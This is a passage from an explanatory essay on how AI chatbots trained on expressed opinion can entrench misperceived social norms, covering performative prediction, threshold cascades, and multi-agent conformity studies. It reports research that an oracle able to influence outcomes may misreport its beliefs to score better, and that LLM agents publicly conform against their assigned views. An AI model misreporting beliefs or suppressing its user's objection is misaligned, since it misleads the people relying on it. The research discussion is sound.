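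The settled model predicts expressed opinion exactly and private opinion badly. Its training loss cannot reveal the error, because the training data contain no private opinions, and the loss is lower for the wrong answer. Suppose someone released a model that correctly reported 70% private support, and students gave it half the weight. They would all know the true figure, but only 53.2% of them would express support. Measured against that data, the truthful model would be 17 points too high. Its average squared error would be 0.277, compared with 0.249 for the settled model, and the next retraining would change its answer to 53.2%.

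The first model's report has no lasting influence, since retraining ends at 46.7% whether that report is 10% or 90%. No particular starting figure is therefore self-fulfilling by Biggs's counterfactual test. The outcome depends on the rule by which the model learns. If each model reported private support, perceived support would stay at 70%, but because each reports expressed support, it falls to 58%.

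These results depend heavily on two assumptions. One is that the model treats silence as a lack of support. If it instead learnt the share of supporters among the students who speak, and all the opponents spoke, its estimate would settle at 63% when $a = 0.5$ and 62% when $a = 0.9$. Students would then believe that 67% and 63% of the campus, respectively, wanted calmer parties. They would still underestimate support but would never mistake the majority for a minority.

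The other is that students' direct knowledge of one another is accurate, but at Princeton it was not. If students judged opinion only by the chatbot and by who spoke up around them, expressed and perceived support would both settle at 32%, however much weight they gave the chatbot. The chatbot would then add nothing to the final misperception. In the illustration, it does harm because it replaces a more accurate source. A real chatbot that replaced an equally inaccurate source would repeat a misperceived norm without entrenching it.

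### If a model were rewarded for coming true

The illustration also has a performative optimum, which is worse than the stable point. With $a = 0.9$, a model that reports no support at all has the lowest performative risk. Students would then think that only 7% of the campus wanted calmer parties, and 18% would say that they did, so the report of zero is false even as a description of what people say. But students' answers are easy to predict when so few express support, so the average squared error is 0.179, compared with 0.231 for the stable model. With $a = 0.5$, the optimal model is off by much less, reporting 44.5% when 46.1% of students express support.

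Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models are close together when sensitivity is low and the loss is well behaved. Their guarantee doesn't help in the 0.9 case, because the maximum distance it gives is slightly greater than the whole range from 0% to 100%.

Ordinary retraining doesn't search for the optimum, because each round takes the latest data as given. The incentive would appear if developers rewarded a model for how well its statements matched the world after people had read them. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, a post on an AI safety forum, describes this problem for an "oracle", an AI system that only makes predictions. Earlier work by the same researchers showed that an oracle that can influence what it predicts may misreport its beliefs even under a strictly proper scoring rule, which normally gives honest predictions the best expected score.

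### What the work of 2026 adds

The results of Perdomo and colleagues require people to respond weakly and smoothly to the model. Later research shows that when $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is above 1, finding even one stable model can be PPAD-hard, which means that computer scientists know of no efficient general method and doubt that one exists. It also shows that a stable model may not exist when responses are abrupt.

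*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids this problem by allowing a mixture of models. It considers "no regret" learning methods, whose average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. If a developer trains a series of models with such a method and picks one at random for each use, the mixture is close to stable, however people respond. In the example that swings between 0 and 1, a model that trains on all past outcomes instead of only the latest approaches one half and stays there.

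Farina and Perdomo suggest that this explains why common training methods prevent runaway feedback. That makes wild swings less of a concern, but it doesn't guarantee that a model's reports are true. A stable mixture looks best in hindsight on data it helped to shape, and so does the settled model on the imaginary campus. Training on accumulated text wouldn't correct that model. If it learnt the average of expressed support over all past rounds, it would still approach 46.7%, only more slowly.

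The number of releases needed to reach stability matters because developers release only a few major models a year, and a norm might change for other reasons in the meantime. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) reports that earlier guarantees for mixtures could require a great many releases, with more needed to get closer to stability, and looks for procedures that need far fewer. Most of this work treats stability as the goal because it spares the developer further retraining. For misperceived norms, reaching stability sooner could simply mean settling on the wrong figure sooner.

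*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) argues that retraining can settle even when a model strongly influences what it predicts, because what it predicts usually has some part that doesn't depend on the model, such as the intrinsic quality of a product. Retraining moves toward this "stable signal". The paper applies the same idea to language models that train on text written by other models.

On the imaginary campus, the stable signal consists of the students who always speak and students' direct knowledge of each other. Without either ($f = 0$ and $a = 1$), each retraining would multiply expressed support by 0.7, so it would fall from 70% to 49%, 34%, 24% and on toward zero. If a fifth of supporters always speak, the fall stops at 32%. A few stubborn dissenters can therefore keep a view from vanishing from the record, but they don't make the record accurate, because retraining cannot separate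 a stable signal of private opinion from one of who is willing to talk.

Applying this to a real norm requires measuring how sensitive people are to the model. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) develops methods for estimating this sensitivity from data and for tracking how uncertainty accumulates from one round to the next. Its methods also cover language models that help generate their own training data. For norms, the main unknown is the weight $a$, which is close to what the missing experiment on chatbot users would measure.

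### When private opinion follows

In the illustration so far, the model's report has fulfilled itself only in a weak sense. The share of students who express support now matches the report exactly, but 70% of students still want calmer parties. The report would fulfil itself in the strong sense if their private opinions also changed to match it.

Biggs makes a similar distinction in explaining why false beliefs about people come true. Sometimes the people accept the belief, as when a student agrees with her teacher that she is bad at mathematics and stops practising. Sometimes they conform without accepting it, as when a prisoner under torture confesses to something he knows he didn't do. Biggs also cites William Whyte's study of a street gang in which some low-ranking members bowled very well on their own. If they started to do well with the group, the others deliberately distracted them,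 so their scores matched their rank even though their skill was unchanged.

The change is easier to reverse in the weak sense than in the strong sense, because the hidden majority still exists. A secret ballot on the imaginary campus would reveal the 70%. But in the illustration, a single announcement wouldn't have a lasting effect. Expressed support would rise from 47% to 53%, the next model would learn the new figure, and within a few retrainings expressed support would be back near 47%, unless students kept giving more weight to the ballot than to the chatbot.

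The basic framework of Perdomo and colleagues can't represent this change. As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, it has no memory, so people respond to each model as if it were the first. Internalisation is a kind of memory, because students whose opinions have changed will respond differently to the same report. Some extensions of the framework let the data depend on the whole history of past models, and a theorem about "lock-in" between a model and its users lets both sides' beliefs change.

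Adding internalisation to the illustration takes one more assumption. Let students give the model half the weight, and let expressed support settle after each change. Then let private support move a tenth of the way towards perceived support in every round:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + 0.1\,(p - v)$$

Private support starts at 70% and perceived support at 58%, so the first round lowers private support to 68.8%. It falls below half after 17 rounds and below 10% after about 65. The number of rounds means little because it depends on the invented figure of a tenth, but the direction doesn't. Some supporters are always silent, so perceived support is always lower than private support, and private support keeps falling towards it. The decline ends only when nobody wants calmer parties, at which point the model's report that nobody wants them is correct.

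Private support is unlikely to collapse completely on a real campus, because the illustration leaves out everything that might counter the decline. The men in Prentice and Miller's 1993 study moved towards the norm they imagined, but their opinions didn't collapse. Suppose that something also pulls private support back towards 70% in each round. If this pull closes a tenth of the remaining distance, it is as strong as internalisation, and private support settles at 57%. If it closes only a fiftieth, private support settles at 26%, and the original majority becomes a minority. Even with the stronger pull, students still believe that 45% of the campus wants calmer parties when 57% does.

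Personal experience is the most obvious candidate for such a force. A student who has spent a night looking after a sick friend has a reason to want calmer parties, whatever anyone else thinks. Experience also helped the best songs recover in Salganik and Watts's music market. It should matter most when people feel the harm of a practice themselves, and least when the harm falls on others or comes late.

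Argument can work in the same way if the silent majority has the better reasons, though someone has to be willing to state them. Merton doubted that education alone could break a vicious circle, because false ideas don't disappear just because people hear the truth. He thought the original assumption had to be abandoned. But he was writing about racial prejudice, which involves hostility as well as error, and a misperceived norm may be easier to correct. To sign their wives up for a job service, most of the husbands in Riyadh only had to learn that other men agreed with them, rather than give up a prejudice.

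Confidential talk has a more direct effect because people learn more about each other and so give less weight to the model. On the imaginary campus, if friends confided in one another enough to lower that weight from 0.9 to 0.5, perceived support would rise from 40% to 58%, and supporters would again know that they were the majority. The effect could be even larger if, as threshold models assume, people speak up only once they think enough others agree. A small change in perceived support could then lead many people to speak up at once.

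## Could AI systems stall a norm that is already changing?

People who have turned against a norm often wait for others to abandon it first. How long they wait depends on what they think others are doing, so outdated beliefs about others can slow the change. An AI system trained on older text might spread such beliefs even if the text was accurate when it was written.

### How a change gathers speed

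*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes this kind of waiting with thresholds. A person's threshold is the share of the group they would have to see acting before they joined in. The paper's main example is a crowd of 100 people in a square where a riot might start. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, another has a threshold of 1, another of 2, and so on up to 99. The first breaks a window, the second joins in, which brings in the third, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window but nobody follows. The two crowds are almost identical, but newspapers would report a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second.

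If $r(t)$ is the share of people acting at time $t$, and $F(r)$ is the share whose threshold is $r$ or lower, then

$$r(t+1) = F[r(t)]$$

The process stops at a level that reproduces itself, where $F(r) = r$. *Modelling social norms* points out that there can be several such levels, so two groups with the same thresholds can settle at different ones. Chance also affects the outcome. Granovetter imagined drawing crowds of 100 at random from a population with evenly spread thresholds. About half of these crowds would produce no rioters or only one.

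People respond to how many others they see acting, so misperception can stop a cascade. Granovetter notes that the model can easily include an error everyone shares, which works like a change in everyone's threshold. In the first crowd, if everyone counted one rioter too few, the second person would never join and the riot would end with one rioter. He also considered people who act in secret, such as villagers who adopt family planning but fear being known as one of the few who have. Enough people may have acted secretly to meet many others' thresholds, but those others don't know it and so don't act.

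Errors that differ from person to person may do less harm than errors many people share. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour makes cascades less sensitive to the exact mix of thresholds, presumably because someone who acts a little early can keep a cascade going when no one else's threshold has been met. If many people get the same outdated answer from the same chatbot, their errors won't vary in this way.

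Kuran used similar reasoning to explain why revolutions take people by surprise. A government that most citizens privately oppose can look secure until a few people protest and make it safer for others to join. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called people who try to start norm cascades "norm entrepreneurs."

### Tipping in the laboratory

Researchers have produced such shifts on purpose. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups. In each round, the researchers paired participants at random, and both partners typed a name for the same pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name.

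In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of members, only 6% of the other participants on average were using the new name by the end, and people who had tried it earlier had gone back to the old one. In the other five groups, where confederates made up 25% to 31%, most of the other participants switched. In one matched pair, the group that switched had just one more confederate than the group that didn't.

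Centola and colleagues stress that the 25% figure is not universal. Nobody in the experiment had a private preference between the names, so there was no hidden majority that wanted to change. Participants also had no emotional attachment to the old name, and such attachment would make a real norm harder to shift.

*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021) studied something closer to a hidden wish for change. Participants' preferences gradually moved away from the established norm, but anyone who broke with it paid a cost. A threshold model correctly predicted whether the norm would change in 96% of the small societies in the experiment. When participants set the cost of nonconformity themselves, they set it too high, and harmful norms persisted. The people who started a change tended to be more willing to take risks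 and to dislike conformity more.

*Social tipping points and forecasting norm change* explains that it is hard to tell outside a laboratory whether a norm reflects current attitudes or has outlasted the attitudes that once supported it. This will also make it hard to attribute a norm's persistence to an AI system, since norms can persist for other reasons.

### Beliefs that lag behind opinion

Thresholds explain how behaviour spreads when preferences are fixed. In *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026) developed a model in which people's actions, private opinions and beliefs about others all change, but at different speeds.

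A person can support the new norm in public ($x = 1$), support the old one ($x = -1$) or stay silent ($x = 0$). Their private opinion, $y$, runs from −1 (strongly for the old norm) to 1 (strongly for the new one), as does their belief about the average opinion of others, $\tilde{y}$. They choose the action with the highest value of

$$u = bx - c|x| + k_1 yx + k_2 \tilde{y}x$$

Here $b$ is the practical benefit of the new norm, and $c$ is the cost of taking a public position. The constant $k_1$ measures how much people care about acting on their own opinion, and $k_2$ measures how much they care about what they think others want.

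For example, let $b$ and $c$ both be 0.2, as in the paper's main simulations, and let $k_1$ and $k_2$ both be 0.5 for convenience. Someone who mildly favours the new norm ($y = 0.3$) but thinks others clearly prefer the old one ($\tilde{y} = -0.5$) gets −0.1 from supporting the new norm and 0 from silence, so she says nothing. If her belief about others rises to −0.2 while her own opinion stays the same, supporting the new norm gets her 0.05, so she speaks up.

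After each round, people also revise their beliefs about others:

$$\tilde{y}_{\text{new}} = \tilde{y} + \alpha_2 (y - \tilde{y}) + \beta_2 (\bar{x} - \tilde{y}) + \gamma_2 b$$

The $\alpha_2$ term moves the belief towards the person's own opinion, because people assume others think as they do. The $\beta_2$ term moves it towards $\bar{x}$, the average behaviour of everyone who takes a public position. The last term reflects the new norm's benefit.

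In the simulations, people start with accurate beliefs, but a perception gap develops without outside interference. The first people to change their minds are too few to affect average behaviour much, so others have little reason to revise their beliefs. Even those who have changed don't immediately assume that others have too. Gavrilets and colleagues conclude that this delay alone can cause pluralistic ignorance, even if nobody lies or stays silent.

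The speed of change depends on the culture. "Tight" cultures have strict norms, and people who break them face severe consequences, while "loose" cultures are more tolerant. In the simulations, opinions change quickly in loose cultures, and the perception gap rises to a sharp peak before shrinking. In tight cultures, both change more slowly and the gap lasts longer. But when the new norm has a practical benefit, it eventually becomes more common in tight cultures than in loose ones, because some people in loose cultures keep acting on a deep attachment to the old norm.

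The gap disappears in the long run if everyone can observe everyone else, but it can persist locally if people see only their own contacts. The length of the long run depends on the topic. Gavrilets and colleagues suggest that 500 rounds of their model could correspond to 50 to 100 days for recycling, where people have several opportunities to act each day, but 10 to 40 years for views on abortion.

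These predictions come from a model in which Gavrilets and colleagues chose the effects of tightness on theoretical grounds, without fitting them to data. They argue that the model may explain a puzzling result from a survey of 55 countries, which found more pluralistic ignorance about climate change in looser cultures. On their account, the survey may have taken place when pluralistic ignorance in those countries was near its peak. But the model could also explain the opposite result if the survey had taken place later. Testing the model would require surveying the same countries repeatedly.

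The model also leaves out biased samples and distortion by news media or algorithms, so it can't predict what chatbots would do. It assumes that people know the current value of $\bar{x}$, which suggests where chatbots could have an effect. Someone who relies on a chatbot may instead be adjusting her beliefs towards an older value.

### Where a model's own delay comes from

A language model's training data end at a cut-off date, and a norm can change after that date, while developers are finishing the model or while people are using it. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* gives the example of handshaking, which suddenly became inappropriate when COVID-19 broke out. A model whose training data ended in 2019 would still have recommended it as good manners.

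The training data also include decades of older text, so text about a recent change may be a small part of the total. Training on so much older text is loosely like having a very long memory, which makes a convention harder to change in Centola and colleagues' theoretical model. People in the model choose a name based on their most recent interactions, and the more interactions they remember, the more confederates it takes to change the convention. The number needed stayed well below half of the group even when people remembered more than 100 interactions. Developers can counteract the effect of older text by giving recent text more weight.

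Daryani and colleagues measured this delay and found that recent models' estimates of national opinion were several years behind the latest surveys. But people's own beliefs about national opinion lag too, so an outdated model slows change only if its estimates are further behind than the beliefs of the people who consult it, or than the sources they would otherwise have consulted.

A model can also report how common a behavior is correctly without mentioning whether it is rising or falling. "About a third of students don't drink" means something different if the figure was a tenth two years ago. Saha and colleagues found that models' predictions for two years tended to be too similar, so a model's answer may miss the change unless someone supplies that information.

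### An illustration of a stalled cascade

How much delay matters can be worked out for a simple case with invented numbers. Suppose that the share of students who openly turn down drinks depends on the share they believe do so, $p$:

$$x = 0.1 + 1.2p \quad \text{(up to a maximum of 1)}$$

This is one of Granovetter's threshold rules. A tenth of students turn down drinks whatever others do, and the rest have thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 75%. If students see each other's behaviour accurately, the share grows from 10% to 22%, 36%, 54%, 74% and 99%, and then to everyone. (Real groups usually include some people who would never join.)

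Now suppose that students give a weight of 0.6 to what they currently see and 0.4 to a chatbot whose information dates from before the change, when nobody turned down drinks. The cascade stops when about 36% of students turn down drinks, because students then believe the share is only 21%, which is too low to persuade anyone else. If developers then retrain the model on the 36% figure, the cascade starts again and reaches about 97%. The next retraining takes it to 100%.

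| Weight on the chatbot | Where the cascade first stops | After one retraining | After two | Retrainings until everyone acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or less | 100% | – | – | 0 |
| 0.4 | 36% | 97% | 100% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 63% | 100% | 2 |
| 0.8 | 13% | 30% | 51% | 4 |
| 1 | 10% | 22% | 36% | 6 |

With a weight of 1, students can't see each other's behaviour, so the cascade advances one step per retraining. A change that would have taken a few parties now takes six retrainings. The cascade still finishes, so an outdated snapshot delays the change but doesn't stop it, provided each retraining replaces the snapshot with the current level.

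A stall lasts only if old information keeps influencing the model after retraining. Suppose that 80% of what the model learns about the practice always describes the time before the change. If people give the chatbot a weight of 0.4, the cascade stops when 54% of them turn down drinks, however often developers retrain the model. At that weight, the stall is permanent only if old information makes up more than 62.5% of what the model learns about the practice. Otherwise, everyone eventually turns down drinks.

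The share of text describing an old norm normally falls as people write about current behaviour. If ten years' worth of text describes the old norm, and people add a year's worth about current behaviour each year, the old norm's share drops to 62.5% after six years. The share falls more slowly if AI systems write much of the new text and keep describing the old norm as current. If they wrote half of the new text, the share would take 30 years to drop to 62.5%. If they wrote 62.5% or more of it, the share would never fall that far, and the stall would never end.

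The illustration may be too optimistic about delay because it assumes that the students who act first never give up. In Centola and colleagues' experiment, people who tried the new name in groups that failed to tip went back to the old one. If four in five of the students who turn down drinks unconditionally gave up before the first retraining, the cascade would need four retrainings instead of two. If all of them gave up, the cascade would collapse, and a newly retrained model's answer that nobody turns down drinks would be correct.

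### Would search and frequent releases solve the problem?

Developers release new versions far more often than most norms change, and many chatbots can search the web as they answer. If a change takes 20 years, a delay of a year or two hardly matters. If it takes weeks, as with handshaking, the news covers it heavily, so a search will find it. On this view, any stall would be short and would mostly affect people who use an old model without search.

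This is a good answer to training cut-offs, but it is less convincing for the early stage of a cascade, when a few people have started to act and nobody has surveyed or written about them. A search can only find what someone has published. Before October 2017, a man in Riyadh could not have learned from a search that 87% of the men in his session supported women working outside the home, because nobody had asked them.

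Web search doesn't necessarily make a model's answers accurate, even when the information exists. Parikh and colleagues found that it did not reliably improve models' estimates of American candidates' popularity, though polls were plentiful. A model that finds both old and new pages can average them or choose the ones with the most links, which tend to be older.

More frequent releases help only if each new model reflects current behaviour more accurately. In the illustration, a lasting stall depends on how much of the model's information is old, and retraining more often on the same mixture doesn't change that. Fresher data also don't help if people who oppose a norm still hide their opposition, because the model will then learn a figure that is recent but still wrong.

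Search may be most useful for norms that researchers survey regularly. If a chatbot can find two comparable surveys from different years, it can report the current level and the direction of change.

### Does it help to know that a norm is changing?

In psychology, a static norm is information about how common a behaviour currently is among other people, and a dynamic norm is information about how that behaviour is changing. *Shifting norms, static behaviour* gives "Some people currently limit eating meat" as an example of a static norm and "more and more people are limiting eating meat" as an example of a dynamic one. Both statements can be true at once, but they may have different effects.

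Sparkman and Walton (2017), in *Dynamic Norms Promote Sustainable Behavior, Even if It Is Counternormative*, tested this in three online and two field experiments. In the online experiments, people who read that others were starting to eat less meat became more interested in eating less themselves. In a café, the message doubled orders of meatless lunches. Customers who read it while queuing were more likely to order a meatless lunch than those who read a message describing only the current norm or one unrelated to eating meat, according to *The effect of dynamic and static norm messages on physical activity behaviours*.

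The online experiments suggested two reasons. People expected meat-eating to become less common and adapted in advance, which the researchers call preconformity. They also inferred that eating less meat must matter to the people making the effort to do it. Neuroscience News' *Changing Behaviors May Be Easier When People See Norms Changing* summarises the last experiment, in which a message about a growing trend led people to do less laundry over three weeks of a drought.

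Later experiments have found smaller effects. *Developing a Scalable Dynamic Norm Menu-Based Intervention to Reduce Meat Consumption* (Sparkman, Weitz and colleagues, 2020) tested such messages on restaurant and online menus. In the first three of four field experiments, vegetarian orders rose by 1 to 2.5 percentage points, and the increase was not always statistically significant. Customers may pay less attention to a line on a menu than to a message someone hands them.

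Other research supports this. *Why should I when no one else does?* reviews 54 studies of messages about environmentally friendly behaviour that only a minority practises. Most static messages didn't work and some had the opposite effect, but most studies that highlighted a trend found that doing so helped. *They approve but they don't act* explains that a static figure can backfire by showing people that the behaviour they are being asked to give up is the norm.

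A chatbot could therefore discourage change by answering accurately. A student who learns that 20% of her peers turn down drinks also learns that 80% don't. If the figure was 5% two years ago, leaving that out may affect what she does, even though the answer is still accurate. In the illustration, where the cascade stopped at 36%, news of the trend would have to add 15 percentage points to students' estimates for everyone to end up turning down drinks. Whether a chatbot could have so large an effect is unknown, because none of these experiments used one.

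There are also reasons to doubt that the results would carry over to chatbots or to other kinds of norms. *Normative messages and students' intentions to engage in collaborative learning* calls the findings on dynamic norms inconsistent and suggests that such messages may work better when they come from someone who seems representative of the group, which a chatbot isn't. Most of the research is also about the environment, and someone who orders a vegetarian lunch risks much less disapproval than someone who breaks a norm about marriage or religion.

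Trends are also easy to misdescribe. *Burdens of proof for dynamic norms interventions*, a blog post about this research, points out that meat consumption has been rising almost everywhere for decades. More people can be trying to eat less meat while total consumption rises. A chatbot that mentioned only the encouraging trend would create another misperception. Without good data, it might also get the direction of a trend wrong, as the models that Saha and colleagues tested often did on democracy and social inequality.

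### When the group consists of AI agents

AI systems could also take part in group discussions, or stand in for people in simulations of how a norm might change. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* tests whether groups of AI agents can escape a false consensus. Each of its 100 scenarios involves 20 agents running on the same model and a policy or norm, such as returning to the office five days a week. The prompts give 16 agents reasons to oppose the policy or norm privately and the other 4 reasons to support it.

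The agents first discuss the policy for two rounds. A norm entrepreneur then says they have serious concerns and asks whether they are the only one. The discussion continues for two more rounds. The study counts the result as a cascade if opposition among the agents rises by more than 30 percentage points.

| Model | Dissenters who conformed in public | The same, without prompts about group opinion and fitting in | Scenarios with a cascade |
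|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.2% | 53.3% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0% | 89.3% | 15% |
| Qwen3 235B | 81.6% | 69.1% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 86.9% | 66.1% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.5% | 70.1% | 6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.9% | 83.5% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 52.4% | 9% |
| Kimi-K2.7 | 93.7% | 91.6% | 0% |

Conformity was highest in scenarios about social relationships (96% on average) and lowest in those about politics (78%). It varied little with who had endorsed the policy, and agents conformed about as much when a few peers had casually mentioned the policy as when a chief executive had ordered it.

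The agents may have conformed because they were instructed to. In the main experiment, the prompts told dissenting agents that others seemed to support the policy and that their goal was to fit in. Without either instruction (the table's third column), conformity fell for most models but stayed above 50% for all of them, and for DeepSeek it rose. The instructions therefore explain only part of the result. However, the remaining prompt still assigned the agents their opinions and described who had backed the policy, so the agents were playing a role in a story about social pressure.

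The study scored statements crudely, by looking for keywords such as "oppose" and "makes sense". It counted a statement with no clear position as conformity, so a dissenter who cautiously changed the subject would count as conforming. When people checked the results for GPT-4o-mini, they agreed with the keyword method 82% of the time and found more conformity than the method had.

The rarity of cascades is also less surprising given that one dissenter in a group of 20 is only 5%, a much smaller share than the minorities that failed to change a name in Centola and colleagues' experiment. The comparison isn't exact, because most of the AI agents already opposed the policy and only had to say so, though the dissenter didn't tell them that they were in the majority.

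In one version of a further test on four models, the norm entrepreneur gave the group the true figure by announcing that an anonymous poll had found 80% opposed. This produced cascades in 36% of scenarios for Llama, 25% for GPT-4o, 8% for GPT-4o-mini and none for Kimi. Saying instead that several people had privately shared the same concerns worked better for Llama (47%) and GPT-4o (64%). The poll announcement had less effect than the results in Riyadh might suggest, but the husbands there acted in private, while the agents had to speak in front of the group.

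*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that models respond to social pressure. Six models voted on whether a group should display an apple or a banana. The prompt told each model which fruit it preferred and that the rest of the group wanted the other one. Four models switched to the group's choice more often when the ballot was public than when it was secret. GPT-5.1 did so once the prompt added that the vote would count in a performance review or that the group would go on working together. Llama 3.1 8B never did. A public ballot didn't make the rest of the group better informed about fruit, so the difference suggests that the models weren't switching just because they thought the others knew more. But the choice of fruit is trivial, and a model has no job to lose, so it is probably imitating how people write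 about such situations.

This evidence is more relevant to AI agents that speak or vote on people's behalf than to chatbots, and it does not show that chatbots make people conform. If an agent tends to go along with a group, it may leave out its user's objection, leaving other members with one fewer sign that the norm is losing support. Bito and colleagues also found that four of the six models were more likely to follow a speaker whom others had supported in earlier discussions, so a few coordinated participants might be able to steer a group of agents.

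The results also matter to researchers who use simulated groups to forecast human behavior. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* argues that such simulations may make norms look more stable than they are, citing revolutions and social movements in which people suddenly spoke up. Those examples are famous because they succeeded, and the study didn't run the same scenarios with people, so the size of any error is unknown. But changing only the model changed the cascade rate from 0% to 48%. A health department that used Kimi-K2.7 to simulate a campaign against heavy drinking might conclude that speaking up was pointless and drop the campaign, even though GPT-4o would have predicted a fair chance of success.

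## Has the feedback loop been observed in use?

The evidence so far concerns one link of the loop at a time. To test the whole loop, researchers would have to observe people and models influencing each other over several rounds of training. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) made the fullest attempt in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, using a theorem, a simulation and a year of real chatbot conversations. They define "lock-in" as one set of beliefs becoming dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade. They call their evidence preliminary, and later research on writing and public discussion has had mixed results.

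### Counting the same evidence twice

In the theory, a user tells a chatbot what she thinks, and developers train the next version on conversations like hers. When she asks again, the chatbot agrees with her, and she becomes more confident because she mistakes it for an independent source. The developers likewise assume that users' views are independent of the model, so her added confidence enters the training data as if it were new evidence.

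Qiu and colleagues model a group of $N$ members, one AI system and $N-1$ people, who all try to estimate an unknown quantity. In each round, every member takes a noisy measurement. Each has a private estimate, based only on their own measurements, and a combined estimate that also includes what they hear from others. People hear only from the AI, and the AI hears from everyone.

Each estimate has a precision, which is how certain its holder is. Members who take in someone else's estimate multiply its precision by a trust weight. The AI gives each person the weight $\lambda_1$, and each person gives the AI the weight $\lambda_2$. (Neither is related to the score λ for a model's answers.) A weight of 1 accepts the other's certainty in full, and a weight of 0.1 cuts it to a tenth.

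If the AI passes on one unit of precision, each person adds $\lambda_2$ units to their own, and the AI then takes back $\lambda_1\lambda_2$ units from each of the $N-1$ people. When the total is below 1, the echo fades. Lock-in occurs when

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

because each trip round the loop then returns more certainty than it started with. Certainty grows exponentially, while the measurements add real information at a steady rate, so new evidence soon counts for almost nothing. The combined estimates freeze near whatever the early measurements suggested, and the chance that this is exactly the true value is zero. (As printed, the theorem refers to the private estimates, which always approach the truth. Its proof concerns the combined ones.)

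With $N = 101$ and both weights at 0.1, the left-hand side is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, which is on the boundary. The estimates still reach the truth there, but along the way people become more certain than their evidence justifies. The group locks in if the weights rise to 0.11, which makes the product 1.21, while the feedback dies out if they fall to 0.09, which makes it 0.81.

With a million users, a chatbot would meet the condition if the weights were just above 0.001. But Qiu and colleagues add in a footnote that people tend to trust each source less as the group grows, and that a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a conversation with five friends. This could change the result. If the AI averages people's views instead of adding up their certainty, $\lambda_1$ is $1/(N-1)$, the size of the group cancels out, and lock-in requires $\lambda_2$ to be above 1. People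 would then have to trust the AI's judgement more than their own. Nobody has measured either weight for a real system.

The theorem also doesn't establish how far the final belief is from the truth. Under the same equations, when 100 people start with no evidence and both weights are 0.11, the error in the final estimate is typically only about 3% as large as the error in a single measurement. Someone working alone would need more than a thousand measurements to do as well. The error is this small because the AI pools everybody's early measurements, and their independent errors mostly cancel out.

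Under pluralistic ignorance, however, people share the same error. Students would misjudge campus opinion even without an AI system, and the loop would only make them more certain. The model therefore can't explain where a misperceived norm comes from, though it may help explain why a survey or a secret ballot fails to correct one. After people's confidence has built up over many rounds, a single new result changes their estimates very little.

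The model also assumes that people don't talk to each other, but they still do, at least online. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) examined communities whose questions a chatbot could answer directly, and its estimate rules out a fall of more than 3.4% in monthly posts. Other researchers have found larger declines elsewhere, including 25% on Stack Overflow, a site for programmers. In the equations, however, conversation makes lock-in easier, because friends who repeat what the same chatbot told them also count as independent sources. Conversation helps only if people say something new, such as a misgiving nobody had posted.

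If double counting is the problem, a model that tracks where its evidence came from should be less prone to it. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes models trained to change their predictions in response to new evidence but not to relayed copies of old evidence. This training reduced amplification in a simulated loop.

### A hundred agents and one authority

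Qiu and colleagues also ran a version of the loop in ordinary language. A hundred agents running on GPT-4.1-Nano held opinions taken from a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of their views. The four topics included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not stepping down after her second cancer diagnosis. The agents took an "authority" running on the same model for an expert, although it got its opinions from them. In each round, they consulted it and then restated their beliefs.

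Another model represented each belief as a number from 0 to 1, with an extreme position at each end. On all four topics, the agents converged near 0.1 or 0.9. On Ginsburg, they started in two groups, with an overall average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds almost all were at about 0.9. In one published exchange, an agent believed that Ginsburg had lost her legacy because of her pride. The authority replied that staying on had reflected her resilience and dedication, and the agent adopted that view at once, although its instructions specified only "slightly elevated trust" in the authority.

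The instructions probably account for some of the convergence. The agents had to take an unambiguous stance, could not call the issue complex, and had to state each belief in fewer than ten words. The authority had to choose one existing belief as its own, so it could not report that opinion was divided. Real people can stay unsure, and real chatbots often describe several views. Some agents did move to more moderate positions despite the instructions, though how often varied by model.

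The simulation also doesn't test misperceived norms, because the agents always told the authority what they really thought. The authority therefore learnt their private opinions and passed them back. Such a loop can make private opinions more alike, but the agents never had to guess what the others believed.

### What the WildChat conversations show

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real use in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models through a third-party website over about a year. They removed 97,809 conversations that began almost identically and were probably automated. A language model then listed the concepts in each conversation, about 5.4 million in all, and an algorithm arranged them in a tree that branches from broad subjects into specific concepts. Their main analysis covers the 2.5% of concepts most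 closely related to morality, politics or religion, which they call "value-laden".

Their main measure of diversity takes two random concepts from users' messages and finds the smallest branch that contains both. "Whisky" and "wine" might share a small branch, while "whisky" and "baptism" might meet only at the trunk. If $|T|$ is the number of concepts in the whole tree and $|B|$ the number in the shared branch, diversity is

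$$D = 1 - \frac{\log \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,|T|/|B|\,\bigr]}{\log |T|}$$

$D$ is 1 when random pairs of concepts are unrelated and 0 when all the concepts are the same. If every pair in a tree of a million concepts shared a branch of a thousand, $D$ would be 0.5.

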